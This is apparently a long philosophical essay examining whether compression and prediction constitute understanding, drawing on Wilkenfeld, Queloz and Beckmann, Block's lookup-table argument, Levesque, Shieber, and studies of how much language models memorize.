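They show that efficient predictors correspond to one kind of compressor, which they call monotone. A monotone compressor preserves alphabetical order, so if one text comes before another, its code does too. Arithmetic coding is monotone and adds at most 2 bits to a whole text. It therefore turns a predictor whose average log loss is δ bits above the minimum possible into a monotone compressor whose average code length is at most δ + 2 bits above that minimum.

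Turning a compressor into a predictor is harder than the reverse. If the decompressor runs on random bits, like the computer in Solomonoff's argument, a text whose code is ℓ bits long comes out with a probability of at least 2^−ℓ. A predictor based on these probabilities therefore has a log loss of at most ℓ bits on that text. To predict the next word, it has to count the random strings that decompress into texts with the right beginning. Texts that begin the same way are neighbours in alphabetical order, and in an order-preserving code the strings that produce them are neighbours too, so the predictor only has to find the first and last. In other codes the strings may be scattered, and there are far too many to check one by one.

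Delétang and colleagues had used a simpler method, which adds each possible next symbol to the text and compares the compressed lengths. It works with any compressor but can introduce a small error at every symbol, and these errors add up over a long text. For instance, if a source produces 0s 60% of the time, lengths in whole bits can't represent the odds exactly.

The second main result depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is probably an example, because recovering the primes from the product seems to be very hard. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, but proving it would also settle the open question of whether P equals NP.

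If they do exist, so do pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient program can tell from coin flips. Suppose that a generator turns a seed of 1,000 bits into 2,000 bits, and that the data consist of those 2,000 bits followed by the seed. A compressor can keep the seed and throw away the rest, since the decompressor can run the generator again. This takes 1,000 bits, and no code does better on average. A predictor, however, meets the 2,000 scrambled bits first. It can't work out the seed from them, so it can do little better than guess, and it loses about 2,000 bits. As the seed gets longer, the gap grows in proportion. (If the seed came first, a predictor could do as well as the compressor.)

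So a program can compress some data optimally and quickly even though no efficient program can predict them well. The Hutter Prize's organizers write that one can prove "the better you can compress, the better you can predict", but with limited computing time this holds only for certain compressors. Mazor and colleagues also prove that if no one-way functions exist, even in a slightly weaker sense, any efficient and nearly optimal compressor yields a nearly optimal predictor, with a small extra error.

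Sutskever's argument is less affected because it starts with a predictor, and every predictor can still be turned into a compressor. But its third premise isn't true of all data. In the example, the shortest code uses the generator, which is the only rule the data follow. An efficient predictor could treat the generator's output as noise and still have about the lowest loss that any efficient predictor can achieve.

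Real text may contain little of this kind apart from encrypted messages and similar material. Human authors can't reverse one-way functions either, so their readers can probably recover most of the regularities in what they write. Poor prediction also doesn't always indicate poor understanding. The engineer who designed the generator understands exactly how it works but would also lose about 2,000 bits on its output.

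### From a good score to understanding

For the last step, Hutter's contest suggests that a program should count as having the same understanding as a person if it fills in missing words equally well. But total code length combines a program's performance on every part of the text, so a program with an excellent memory for markup and stock phrases can match a person's total while understanding much less of the subject.

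In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated from people's guesses of the next letter in English texts that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The record-holding program in the Hutter Prize needs about 0.89 bits per character of Wikipedia. The comparison is rough, because Wikipedia's markup is easy to predict and Shannon's texts had none. Still, it would be odd to conclude that this program, which runs on an ordinary computer, understands Wikipedia about as well as a person does.

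A better test would score only the words that are hard to guess without understanding, such as the murderer's name or "two" in the passage about HTML. But whoever chose the words would need some idea of what understanding involves beyond a short code, so code length would be evidence of understanding and could no longer define it.

David Dowe and Alan Hájek used compression more cautiously in *A Non-Behavioural, Computational Extension to the Turing Test* (1998). In response to thought experiments in which a machine converses perfectly without understanding, they proposed that a machine should pass the Turing test and also have a compressed representation of the subject it talks about. The machine must still answer questions however well it compresses, so an examiner can ask directly about death caps even if they rarely come up in the training text.

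## Philosophers' versions: a compressed kernel, or a model that makes compression possible

Dowe and Hájek wanted a machine to have a compressed representation of its subject as well as the ability to answer questions about it. Wilkenfeld argues in *Understanding as Compression* that human understanding consists of this combination. Queloz and Beckmann disagree. They think that understanding something means having a certain kind of mental model of it, and that having the model enables people to compress things. The two accounts agree about Kepler and most ordinary cases, so only unusual cases distinguish them.

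### Fewer facts to take for granted

Both accounts have a predecessor in unificationism, the theory that scientists understand the world better when they can derive more of it from fewer assumptions. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, arrived at this theory by asking why describing molecules helps anyone understand boiling water. Familiarity can't be the reason, since many people are familiar with refrigerators without knowing why they work, and physicists explain ordinary light in terms of electromagnetic waves, which are much less familiar.

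His main example is the theory that gases consist of moving molecules. Physicists can derive from it the law that relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. If they could derive nothing else, he says, they would only have exchanged one unexplained fact for another. But the same assumption, that molecules obey the laws of mechanics, also accounts for how fast gases diffuse and how much heat it takes to warm them. Those laws also cover planets and falling stones. Our overall understanding improves because there are fewer independent facts to accept, however strange the remaining ones are.

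Counting independent facts is difficult because anyone can join the gas laws, Galileo's law and Kepler's laws with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman therefore counts only statements that people could accept on separate grounds. The combined law splits into several such statements, since the evidence for Kepler's laws isn't evidence about gases. But Friedman admits that he has nothing "very illuminating" to say about when grounds are separate.

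Measuring code length handles this trick better, because joining laws with "and" saves no bits, whereas deriving them from a shorter set of assumptions does. It does require choosing a code. Later unificationists stayed with counting. Philip Kitcher counted patterns of argument, so that a theory unifies if people can derive many conclusions by reusing a few patterns. For Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert, a person understands a phenomenon by connecting it to what they already believe, in a way that makes the whole more unified. According to Queloz and Beckmann, Wilkenfeld was the first to bring information-theoretic compression into the philosophy of understanding.

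### A short kernel and the ability to unpack it

Wilkenfeld starts with his logic students. Just before their first exam, some could probably recite more facts about logic than he could. One might have memorised a derivation of twenty or thirty steps that he never has. He remembers some basic facts, rules and rules of thumb, and uses them to rebuild the derivation when he needs it. He thinks this ability is what "understanding" means, not just a result of understanding.

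On his definition, one person understands a thing better than another, in a given context, to the extent that the first can generate more useful information about it from an accurate and shorter representation. This representation is the kernel, and the person also needs a mental process for unpacking it. "Useful" excludes information such as which fonts a logic textbook uses. The person must also have some idea of which information is relevant, or else someone who produced facts indiscriminately would count as understanding better. And the kernel mustn't generate too many falsehoods. Without this condition, a single contradiction would be the best kernel, because every statement follows from a contradiction in classical logic.

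A fellow student of his once memorised an entire proof that a system of logic is sound, meaning that its rules never lead from truths to a falsehood. The student would have been lost if he had forgotten even a trivial step in the middle. An experienced logician could also get stuck, for instance by forgetting the system's rules, but can rebuild much more of the proof from far less information.

Whether the logician needs "less" than the student depends on what we count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the proof takes 5,000 bits to write out, and that the logician needs only 400 bits of reminders but has a general skill at proofs that would take 100,000 bits to describe. For this one proof, the student has much the shorter description, 5,000 bits against 100,400. The skill saves 4,600 bits on each proof of this size, so the logician's total becomes shorter only at the twenty-second proof.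 Wilkenfeld's verdict is surely right, but code length supports it only if we leave the skill out of the count or consider much more logic than a single proof.

Some readers suspected that the definition relied entirely on usefulness and that compression added nothing. Wilkenfeld replies that people who understand something can apply what they have to new cases. Someone who can derive one new consequence from a mathematical theory doesn't understand it as well as someone who can produce whole new proofs from it. So the ratio between what a person stores and what they can generate has to matter, and that ratio measures compression.

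He also argues that understanding has to simplify, however complicated the world is. A person's understanding of heat has to fit inside their head, and the motions of all the molecules don't. This is true, but it shows only that understanding is smaller than the thing understood. It doesn't show that a person with a shorter theory understands more than a person with a longer one, when both theories fit in a head.

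Single events, like the house fire, seem to be a problem for any compression account. When Wilkenfeld tells his six-year-old daughter that he is late because a meeting ran long, she understands why he is late, though she may have no broader theory of meetings. He answers that his wife, who has sat through meetings, understands it better because she can work out what probably delayed the meeting and how he felt about it. He similarly treats causes as information that is usually good for generating more information. This is a reasonable account of why his wife understands more than his daughter, but it explains less about what the daughter's small understanding consists of, since she has compressed nothing.

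The most important restriction comes in his reply to whether every compression improves understanding. "Technically the answer should be no," he writes. A person might notice that a proof contains a run of similar symbols, remember a rule for that stretch and learn the rest by rote. This would save some memory without helping anyone understand the proof. He says this would be a very unusual way for a person to store a proof, though a fine one for a computer, and his account concerns what understanding consists of in persons. The kinds of compression that people find useful mostly bring understanding. So the best-known philosophical defender of the identity claim defends it for human beings, and leaves open whether a language model that compresses text very well understands anything.

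Morales Carbonell (2023), in *Compressing Graphs*, develops the idea by asking what format the representation has. He proposes a graph, a set of points joined by lines that can stand for causal, logical or spatial relations. His example has four points, a, b, c and d, and the lines a–b, b–c, a–c and c–d. Instead of listing the lines, one can say that every pair of points is joined except a–d and b–d. This is again a two-part code, with a general rule followed by corrections. The saving is slight here but can be large in a big graph.

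He is more cautious than Wilkenfeld about how useful compression is. A more compressed graph may serve a particular task worse, because reading off the answer takes more work. He also distinguishes compressing a graph from summarising it, which keeps only the features that matter for some purpose. Measuring how much a person's graph compresses the world itself would require a complete description of the world, so in practice people can only compare one representation with another.

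### A model that mirrors its subject

Brahe catalogued where the planets had been, but it was Kepler who could predict where they would go. Under Kepler's laws, each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and planets farther from the Sun take longer to go round. Given these laws, a few numbers, such as the size of the orbit and how far it departs from a circle, can replace pages of positions.

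The stenographer's shorthand exploits patterns too, but only patterns in Brahe's notation. It would work on other records in that notation, but it doesn't help predict where Venus will be next month. Queloz and Beckmann call compression "promiscuous", because people can compress the same data by grasping quite different structures. To find out what someone understands, we have to ask which structure they have grasped.

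On their definition, a system understands a domain if it has a model that captures how the domain's parts are related and helps it predict and compress the domain's data. They take the idea of such a model from Kenneth Craik, who in 1943 described an inner representation with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it represents. Understanding is deeper when the model is more compressed, more accurate or applicable to more things. Newton's understanding was deeper than Kepler's partly because his laws also covered moons, comets and tides, which Kepler's three laws did not.

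Queloz and Beckmann describe compression as the "shadow" that such a model casts. They express the aim of learning as making the following sum as small as possible:

L(D|M) + λL(M)

With λ = 1, this is the length of a two-part code. A larger λ puts more weight on a simple model. Suppose that model A takes 100 bits to state and leaves 1,000 bits of data unexplained, while model B takes 600 bits and leaves 400. With λ = 1, B wins with a total of 1,000 against A's 1,100. With λ = 2, A wins with 1,200 against B's 1,600, although A compresses the data less. They suggest that a physicist looking for a unifying law might have reason to set λ high, and an ethnographer attentive to local detail might set it low. The choice matters less as data accumulate. With ten times as much data of the same kind, A would win only if λ were above 12, rather than above 1.2.

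People want to predict future data but can learn only from past data. A complicated model may fit the past data by picking up chance patterns that won't recur, so some preference for simplicity helps even a person who works alone. Queloz and Beckmann think this preference and the limits of human memory only partly explain why people prize theories as compact as Kepler's, and they give a social explanation for the rest.

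According to Queloz and Beckmann, the concept of understanding is for assessing the pilots, doctors and other experts whom people have to rely on but have hardly seen at work. A track record takes a long time to examine and may come entirely from easy cases, so people instead ask a few probing questions to find out whether the expert has the kind of model that will still work when something unusual happens. The concept also helps people find good teachers. Both uses favour models that fit into a few clear principles, since a doctor may have only a minute to justify a diagnosis and a teacher has to get the whole subject across.

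This is plausible, but they support it with an argument about what the concept is useful for. It would also be hard to measure how much of the preference for simple theories has a social origin, since a hermit trying to predict the weather would also benefit from avoiding needless complication.

A system trained only to predict doesn't have to justify itself to patients or teach students, so the social story leads Queloz and Beckmann to expect what they call opaque understanding from such systems. This kind of understanding is highly accurate but relies on a model too complicated for anyone to take in. Their examples are neural networks and large climate models. Historians tend towards the opposite, since their schemas about motives and political pressures are simple but only modestly predictive.

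If the model captures the structure of the domain and not merely that of the text, this qualifies as "understanding" under the definition, which is a real concession to machines. But opacity isn't the same as a large L(M), although Queloz and Beckmann plot the two on one axis. Even a huge network can have a small L(M) under prequential coding, which doesn't make it easier to read, and hardly anyone can think with some models that are clearly short.

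### One connective for all of logic

Logicians usually work with several connectives, such as "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". They could manage with one. The Sheffer stroke, written ↑ here, means "not both", so A ↑ B is false only when A and B are both true. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sheffer Stroke* notes, it is functionally complete, which means that it can express all the other connectives. For example:

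not A = A ↑ A

A or B = (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B)

In 1917 Jean Nicod went further and showed that a single axiom, with a suitable rule of inference, is enough to derive the whole logic of these connectives:

(A ↑ (B ↑ C)) ↑ ((D ↑ (D ↑ D)) ↑ ((E ↑ B) ↑ ((A ↑ E) ↑ (A ↑ E))))

In 1993 the philosopher Paul Humphreys used such systems to argue against the unificationists. Systems with one connective and one axiom give almost everyone less understanding of logic than the usual collection of connectives and axioms does, even though they are more unified and so, on the unificationist view, should give more.

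Wilkenfeld answers that the stroke system isn't a compression at all for most people, because they can't unpack it. They can only learn it by rote, as the student did with his soundness proof, which was for a system with the Sheffer stroke as its only connective. Someone suggested to him that the stroke is just unfamiliar. He replies that Gottlob Frege's axiomatic system used only "not" and "if … then", which everybody knows, and the later invention of natural deduction still seems to have advanced understanding.

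Queloz and Beckmann call the stroke a false economy. It makes L(M) smaller, since there is only one connective to define, but it makes L(D|M) larger, because ordinary statements become so long. They need eleven strokes to write "A if and only if B". In fact five are enough:

(A ↑ B) ↑ ((A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B))

That is still clumsy next to a single symbol. But length can't be the main problem, because abbreviations would fix it. A logician could state once that "A or B" is short for (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and likewise for the other connectives, and from then on every statement would be as short as usual. Finding proofs from Nicod's axiom would still be very hard, and description length doesn't measure that difficulty. Queloz and Beckmann also say that a model must be easy to manipulate in thought, and this seems to be the part of their answer that works. It closely resembles Wilkenfeld's requirement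 that people be able to use the kernel they have.

They add that the stroke does help someone who studies logic itself. The fact that one connective suffices is a real discovery, and they think that finding such a compression took real understanding. That may be true of Nicod. But Wolfram (2018), in *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding*, describes how a single axiom for logic appeared on his computer screen in January 2000, after he had already shown that nothing simpler was possible. If a computer search can find the shortest possible axiom, then finding a very short description isn't always a sign that the finder understands the subject.

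### Zip files and long memories

A program that makes .zip files compresses text without understanding what the text is about. Wilkenfeld doesn't see this as an objection, because the program isn't a person. He thinks that people often understand something when they compress as a computer would. Storing the colours of a painting as a pattern is usually a poor way to understand it, but knowing that the next patch is probably blue helps somewhat in understanding Picasso's *The Old Guitarist*.

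Queloz and Beckmann can't dismiss the program as easily, because their definition covers any cognitive system. They reply that the program picks up real structure, such as which strings recur and which symbols are common. Delétang and colleagues even used an ordinary file compressor to generate new data, though the output was noisy. So the program has captured patterns in the text, but nothing about the text's subject.

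This is a good reply to people who think zip files show that compression has nothing to do with structure. But if any model that captures structure and helps with prediction amounts to understanding, then the program understands repetition in files, if only a little. Queloz and Beckmann could accept that, or they could say that the program isn't a cognitive system, in which case they would have to explain what makes something one. Defenders of the identity claim face the same choice, and some would readily accept that the program understands a little.

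People with excellent memories raise the opposite worry. They have no need to compress, and it would be unfair to conclude that they don't understand. Wilkenfeld says that a person can store the same information in both forms. He knows the multiplication table up to twelve by heart, but he could also rebuild it from addition, so he understands multiplication. (Even God, he adds, could understand things in this way.)

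That seems right, but it changes what "compression" means. Someone who keeps both the table and the method for rebuilding it stores more than someone who keeps only the table. The kernel saves space only if its owner forgets the rest. The person therefore only has to be able to generate a lot from a little, whatever else they remember. Queloz and Beckmann can say this more directly, since for them the model is what counts, whether or not anyone uses it to save space.

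### The curve through twenty-two points

In a footnote, Wilkenfeld concedes that on his definition, the wrong curve can give more understanding of a set of data than the right one. His example is a graph of 22 points that roughly follow a quadratic curve, which has three coefficients. A tenth-degree polynomial has eleven and can follow the points more closely. He thinks that, on his definition, someone who wants to understand only these 22 points would do better to record the tenth-degree curve. Intuitively, though, someone who knows the quadratic and the error at each point understands the data better, because the quadratic is the real pattern.

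He may be conceding more than he needs to. The comparison counts the quadratic's errors but not the other curve's, although a curve with eleven coefficients will generally miss most of 22 points as well. The two-part code he adopts as his measure counts both. Suppose the quadratic is correct and the errors are ordinary random noise. Eight extra coefficients would then typically shrink the errors by about a quarter, which saves roughly 0.4 bits per point, or 9 bits in all. Encoding those coefficients would take 40 bits even at 5 bits each, so the quadratic would have the shorter total code by about 31 bits.

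Still, the principle behind the concession holds despite the arithmetic. With so few data, a wrong curve will sometimes be the shortest description by luck, and then Wilkenfeld has to say that whoever has it understands those data best. He softens this by adding that the quadratic is better for understanding where the data fit into the wider world, because it predicts new points. For Queloz and Beckmann, only prediction matters, since learners are ultimately trying to predict future data and use past data only as a means to that end. On their view, a lucky curve that fails on the twenty-third point never captured any structure. Their answer is closer to how people talk, because few would say that they understood 22 measurements but not what was being measured.

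### Wisdom that nobody can write down

Aristotle held that practical wisdom doesn't reduce to rules. A wise judge or a good friend sees what to do in a situation without consulting a principle, and might be unable to state one afterwards. If this is one of the best kinds of understanding, then perhaps some understanding involves no compression.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that a mental model can be tacit. A chess grandmaster's feel for positions shows in their moves, even when they can't put it into words. Likewise, wise people pick out the features of a dilemma that matter and anticipate what will help, without storing every detail of every dilemma they have faced. Their ability to cope with new cases is evidence that they have compressed the old ones. Wilkenfeld could say the same, since his definition doesn't require people to be able to state their kernel.

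The argument is weakest where it infers a compressed model from success with new cases. A judge might simply remember thousands of cases in detail and treat each new one like the most similar old ones. This judge would anticipate a good deal, so L(D|M) would be low, but the model would include every remembered case, so L(M) would be enormous. Human judges surely forget a lot, and probably do something in between. But nobody can measure the length of a wise person's model, and if every success in a new situation counts as evidence of compression, it is hard to see what could count against it. Queloz and Beckmann are more convincing when they say that practical wisdom lies near one end of a scale and mathematical physics near the other, and that the need to teach and justify keeps leading people to put wisdom into maxims.

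### Whether anything is left over

The disagreement is partly about what "compression" means. Wilkenfeld's kernel, with a process for unpacking it, is very close to what Queloz and Beckmann call a mental model. But he uses "compression" to mean having the kernel, while they use it to mean the saving in bits that the model makes possible.

But for Wilkenfeld, it is enough that someone has a short, accurate representation of a thing and can use it, while Queloz and Beckmann also require the representation to reflect how the thing's parts are related. The stenographer example shows why. Suppose two people with extraordinary memories learn Brahe's catalogue, one in longhand and the other in shorthand. Both can recite every position, but the second has a shorter representation. Taken at face value, Wilkenfeld's definition implies that the second person understands the planets better, which is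 absurd. He could reply that astronomers want to know future positions, which neither person can supply. That gives the right answer, but only because the context has ruled out the information that the shorthand compresses.

Queloz and Beckmann have their own problem, which is to explain what a model needs, beyond getting things right, to reflect the structure of its subject. A person with a good enough kernel could show every sign of understanding they list, such as answering what-if questions. The two accounts would disagree about a short rule that gave every correct answer about the planets, including what would happen if one of them were heavier, but contained nothing that corresponded to masses, distances or forces. Wilkenfeld would have to say that a skilled user of the rule understands the planets, and Queloz and Beckmann would have to deny it. They might well doubt that such a rule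 could exist. If it can't, the two accounts attribute understanding to the same people, provided we consider enough of the subject, and the short description works because it mirrors the subject's structure.

On either account, correct answers don't settle whether someone understands. Understanding also depends on how much the person had to store to produce them, according to Wilkenfeld, or on what the person's model captures, according to Queloz and Beckmann. Two people could give the same answer to every exam question and differ in both respects.

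## The lookup-table objection: right answers without the right process

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that replies sensibly to anything anyone types but understands nothing. He uses it to argue against defining intelligence by behaviour. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, so the argument also bears on understanding.

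### Block's machine

People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagines a huge team of programmers who list every such conversation in which the second speaker's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and repeats the process.

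This machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he can play chess.

Block rejects the objection that every machine gets its intelligence from its programmers. If programmers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, he says, its intelligence would be its own, much as children's intelligence is their own and not their parents'. He thinks the lookup-table machine is unintelligent because its information processing lacks "richness", and that it would be just as unintelligent if its list had come about by cosmic accident. He admits he can't say much about what richness is,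 but thinks one clear case without it is enough. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. The process needn't be human, and he would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours.

### What an uncompressed system looks like

People who equate understanding with compression can accept all of this. They can agree that a lookup table understands nothing, because it only retrieves a ready-made response stored for each possible input, with no compression. Dowe and Hájek added compression to the Turing test to exclude machines of this kind.

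The lookup table is a bigger problem for claims about prediction alone. A table that listed the true probability of each next token after every possible beginning of a text would have the lowest possible average log loss. If predicting the next token well means understanding the reality behind it, as Sutskever said, this table would understand everything people write about. One can avoid that conclusion by also counting the size of the model, which the usual training loss leaves out, or by arguing that nobody could ever have such a table.

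Nobody could. With 50,000 possible tokens and 100 positions, the number of sequences is

50,000^100 = 5^100 × 10^400 ≈ 10^470.

Most possible sequences of a hundred tokens are gibberish, but excluding those still leaves too many for a lookup table to store. A hundred tokens of English make about 75 words. At roughly five bits per word, in line with Shannon's estimate, there are about 2^375, or 10^113, plausible passages of that length, while a generous estimate of the number of atoms in the universe is 10^100. Each further word multiplies the number of passages by 32, whereas a program that computes its replies needs only a little more memory for a longer conversation.

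### Adding twenty numbers

The computer scientist Hector Levesque uses this difference to reply to John Searle's Chinese Room in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). In Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following instructions in a book. Nobody knows what such a book would contain, so Levesque switches to a task everyone understands, adding twenty ten-digit numbers.

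His Book A lists the answer to every such problem. He agrees that a person who used it would only be looking up sums. But the book would need 10^200 entries, so every atom in the universe would have to hold 10^100 of them. A partial book wouldn't help either, because one with 10^20 entries would contain the answer to a randomly chosen problem only about once in 10^180 tries.

Book B is a pamphlet with a table of the 100 sums of two single digits and instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. Levesque thinks that someone who memorises the pamphlet has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition and don't know that the marks are numbers.

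Book C comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, 10^20 sums in all. A person following the book uses the device repeatedly, going down the list and keeping track of the carries. Levesque counts this as adding too, since it is ordinary addition with ten-digit blocks in place of digits. But he would not say that someone could add if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers and they read the answer off the device in one step.

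| Method | Stored sums | Problems it covers | Does the user add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book A | 10^200 | 10^200 | No |
| Book B | 100 | 10^200 | Yes |
| Book C | 10^20 | 10^200 | Yes |
| Book C's device alone | 10^20 | 10^20 | No |

The last two rows have the same store, so its size can't be what matters. A compressionist will notice that Levesque says "no" exactly where there are as many stored sums as problems, and someone who cares about processing will notice that he says "yes" exactly where the user breaks the problem into parts and combines the results. Both are right, and their observations coincide because a person with fewer stored answers than questions has to get the rest some other way.

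Levesque infers that if nobody can fake addition, nobody can fake Chinese conversation, which is far more complicated. This inference is less convincing, because each addition problem has one right answer, whereas a speaker who doesn't follow a question can make a joke or change the subject.

### How long memory alone could last

Stuart Shieber, another computer scientist, calculates how long a test has to be to rule out memorisation. He accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, so he adds a condition: an agent is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever people say, without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. He thinks an ordinary Turing test can show, with a tiny chance of error, that a machine meets this condition.

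A judge can try only a sample of conversations, so Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, first has to show that success in the sample is evidence of a general ability. He compares this to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 out of 100 land on red, probably more than half the board is red. Likewise, a machine that could handle at most half of all possible conversations would have less than about a 1 in 500 chance of succeeding in more than 75 of 100 randomly chosen ones. With 1,000 conversations, the chance of succeeding in more than three quarters is below about 1 in 10^27.

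The second step is to estimate how long a conversation the table could cover before it became too large to store. *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006) takes an estimate that the universe can hold at most 10^120 bits and increases it to 10^200 to be safe. The table doubles in size with each extra bit of conversation, so it would exceed even this limit after roughly 670 bits, which is around 140 words or less than a minute of talk. The calculations for *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) also allow for the time a stored reply takes to reach the judge at the speed of light, which reduces the longest possible conversation to about 27 seconds. A memory with a radius of one mile, holding a terabit per cubic centimetre, could cover less than six seconds.

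The storage argument is very strong against a complete table. The sampling argument depends on the judge choosing at random from all possible conversations, but real judges ask common questions, such as what the weather is like or where someone grew up. A machine that stored answers to likely questions would do much better with these judges than the fraction of possible conversations it covered would suggest. Shieber claims only to have answered Block, and allows that some other argument might show that the test is insufficient.

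### Why Block isn't worried about size

Block anticipates the objection and roughly estimates that an hour-long test would require about 10^1500 stored conversations. He replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a view about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample refutes such a view. He adds that if matter were infinitely divisible, the list might fit inside a head, and people in such a world could have the same psychology as we do.

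He is right about definitions. The identity claim is also about what understanding is, so its defenders can't dismiss a counterexample just because it is physically impossible. Defenders of the sufficiency claim, however, can restrict it to systems that could actually exist, which makes the size of the universe relevant.

Block also points out that anyone who adds a condition about storage has conceded his main point, because storage is part of what goes on inside the machine. I think compressionists should agree, since the length of the description a system uses is also a fact about its insides.

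### A short program with the same replies

Suppose someone replaces the table with a short program that gives the same replies. If the program understands the conversation, is that because it is short or because of how it works?

Compressionists can argue that compression and the right process go together. A short program can't store a separate entry for each conversation, so it must reuse the same parts, such as facts about Aunt Bertha's life and ways of working out what a question means. To explain how such a short program answers correctly, we would probably have to credit it with concepts and reasoning.

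Block describes some compact machines that he considers arguably unintelligent. One predicts what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. Your body has about 10^28 atoms, so even at 1,000 bits each, the starting state would take only 10^31 bits, far less than a table of 10^1500 conversations would need. Another machine applies a theory of your psychology. Block imagines a robot with a tiny person inside who reads only Chinese and has a manual describing your mind. When someone asks for your favourite philosopher, the person works out, without understanding the question, that you would make the noise "Heraclitus". These cases are weak evidence. Block called his argument incomplete, and Shieber reports that Block later said it went too far. A machine that goes through all the steps of your reasoning may well have the richness that the lookup table lacks.

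A different case separates brevity from processing more cleanly. Suppose the short program, when switched on, writes out its reply to every possible conversation, then erases everything except that list and a search routine. The original program is as short as before and the replies are the same, but when the conversation begins, the judge is talking to Block's machine, which only looks up its replies.

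The list still has a short description, which is the program that wrote it. Block's original table may have one too, because he allows the programmers to work out Aunt Bertha's replies from a psychological theory of her. Anyone who had that theory could compress the table enormously, but the machine doesn't contain the theory. So it can't be enough that a short description exists. The system also has to use the description, as with the copied program for π.

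This requirement gives the right result for the table, but length doesn't settle much beyond that. Book C stores 10^18 times as many sums as Book B, yet its user still adds. The kind of processing seems to be what matters. Brevity is very good evidence of the right kind, because nothing that fits in our universe could give so many right answers from storage alone.

Block's side has a difficulty too, because a program can mix processing with lookup. Programmers often speed up software by calculating results in advance and storing them. Levesque describes a version of Book B that handles two digits at a time and stores 10,000 sums instead of 100. One could keep increasing the number of digits until each whole problem was a single entry, as in Book A. Although the person with Book B adds and the person with Book A doesn't, no step in between is obviously the one where adding stops. If the difference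 is one of degree, compression, which also comes in degrees, may describe it better than a sharp line between processing and lookup.

### How much a trained model can store

For actual language models, the question is how much they have memorised. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small models on random data. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. Random data have no patterns to learn, so if a trained model can encode one of these sequences in 504 bits, it must have stored the other 200.

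The researchers added up the savings over all the sequences and repeated the experiment with larger and larger datasets. The total rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 complete sequences. Across models, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling parameter precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

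These are lower bounds, since better training might let a model store more. Other methods give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter, based on invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 for its own family of models in a test on random data.

Even the highest of these estimates leaves far too little room for a training set. Take the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, an open model from 2024 that Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter it can store

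8 billion × 3.6 ≈ 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes.

A token is about four characters long. At one bit per character, which is very good compression, the training text comes to about 60 trillion bits, roughly 2,000 times the model's capacity. The model could therefore hold at most about 0.05% of the text, or around 50,000 books, and would then have no room for anything else. Even if all 16 bits in each parameter stored text, the training text would be more than 450 times what the model could hold.

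The same calculation works for newer models. A model would need slightly more than one parameter per token to store its training text, but contemporary models have at least 100 training tokens per parameter, according to Morris and colleagues. Even at 20 tokens per parameter, the text would be over 20 times too big for the model to store.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary web text. Performance on new text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity, and improved once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a model without room to store every passage has to share information between passages, so it learns general patterns. This is roughly what compressionists would predict.

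### Many small rules

A model that can't store every sentence might still store many rules of thumb. Block mentions ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It looked for keywords, so if someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. That one rule handles an unlimited number of sentences about fathers without understanding any of them. Weizenbaum's secretary nevertheless asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private. Block suggests that a fairly small table with a "bag of tricks" like this might converse as well as most people do in a long and boring test.

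ELIZA had a tiny set of rules, but the Llama model has room for nearly 300 million if each takes 100 bits. Most new sentences consist largely of familiar parts, so such rules would often work on text the model had never seen. The size calculations exclude a table with one entry per input, but not a set of rules that each cover many inputs.

The switch from memorising to generalising doesn't rule out a lookup table either. Morris and colleagues count information as memorised if it helps with a particular passage beyond what a reference model can already predict, so storing a phrase that is common across the web would count as generalisation. A model that stopped storing whole sentences and stored common phrases instead would therefore appear to have begun generalising, and in a sense it would have.

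Enough rules of thumb could get many sums right without any general method for carrying. To add 3,412 and 2,975, one rule might supply the last digit, 7, and another might put the answer a little under 6,400. Levesque's argument doesn't apply to such rules, because it concerns procedures that get every sum right. Researchers have found local heuristics inside some trained models.

A large set of such rules would compress text well, and far better than any table. The sufficiency claim therefore needs a compression threshold that local rules can't reach, and nobody knows where that is for ordinary text. Average log loss is a poor way to look for it because the rules may fail only in rare cases. Levesque's randomly chosen lists of numbers are a better test because hardly any will resemble a sum the model has seen.

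## The grounding objection: patterns among symbols do not fix what they mean

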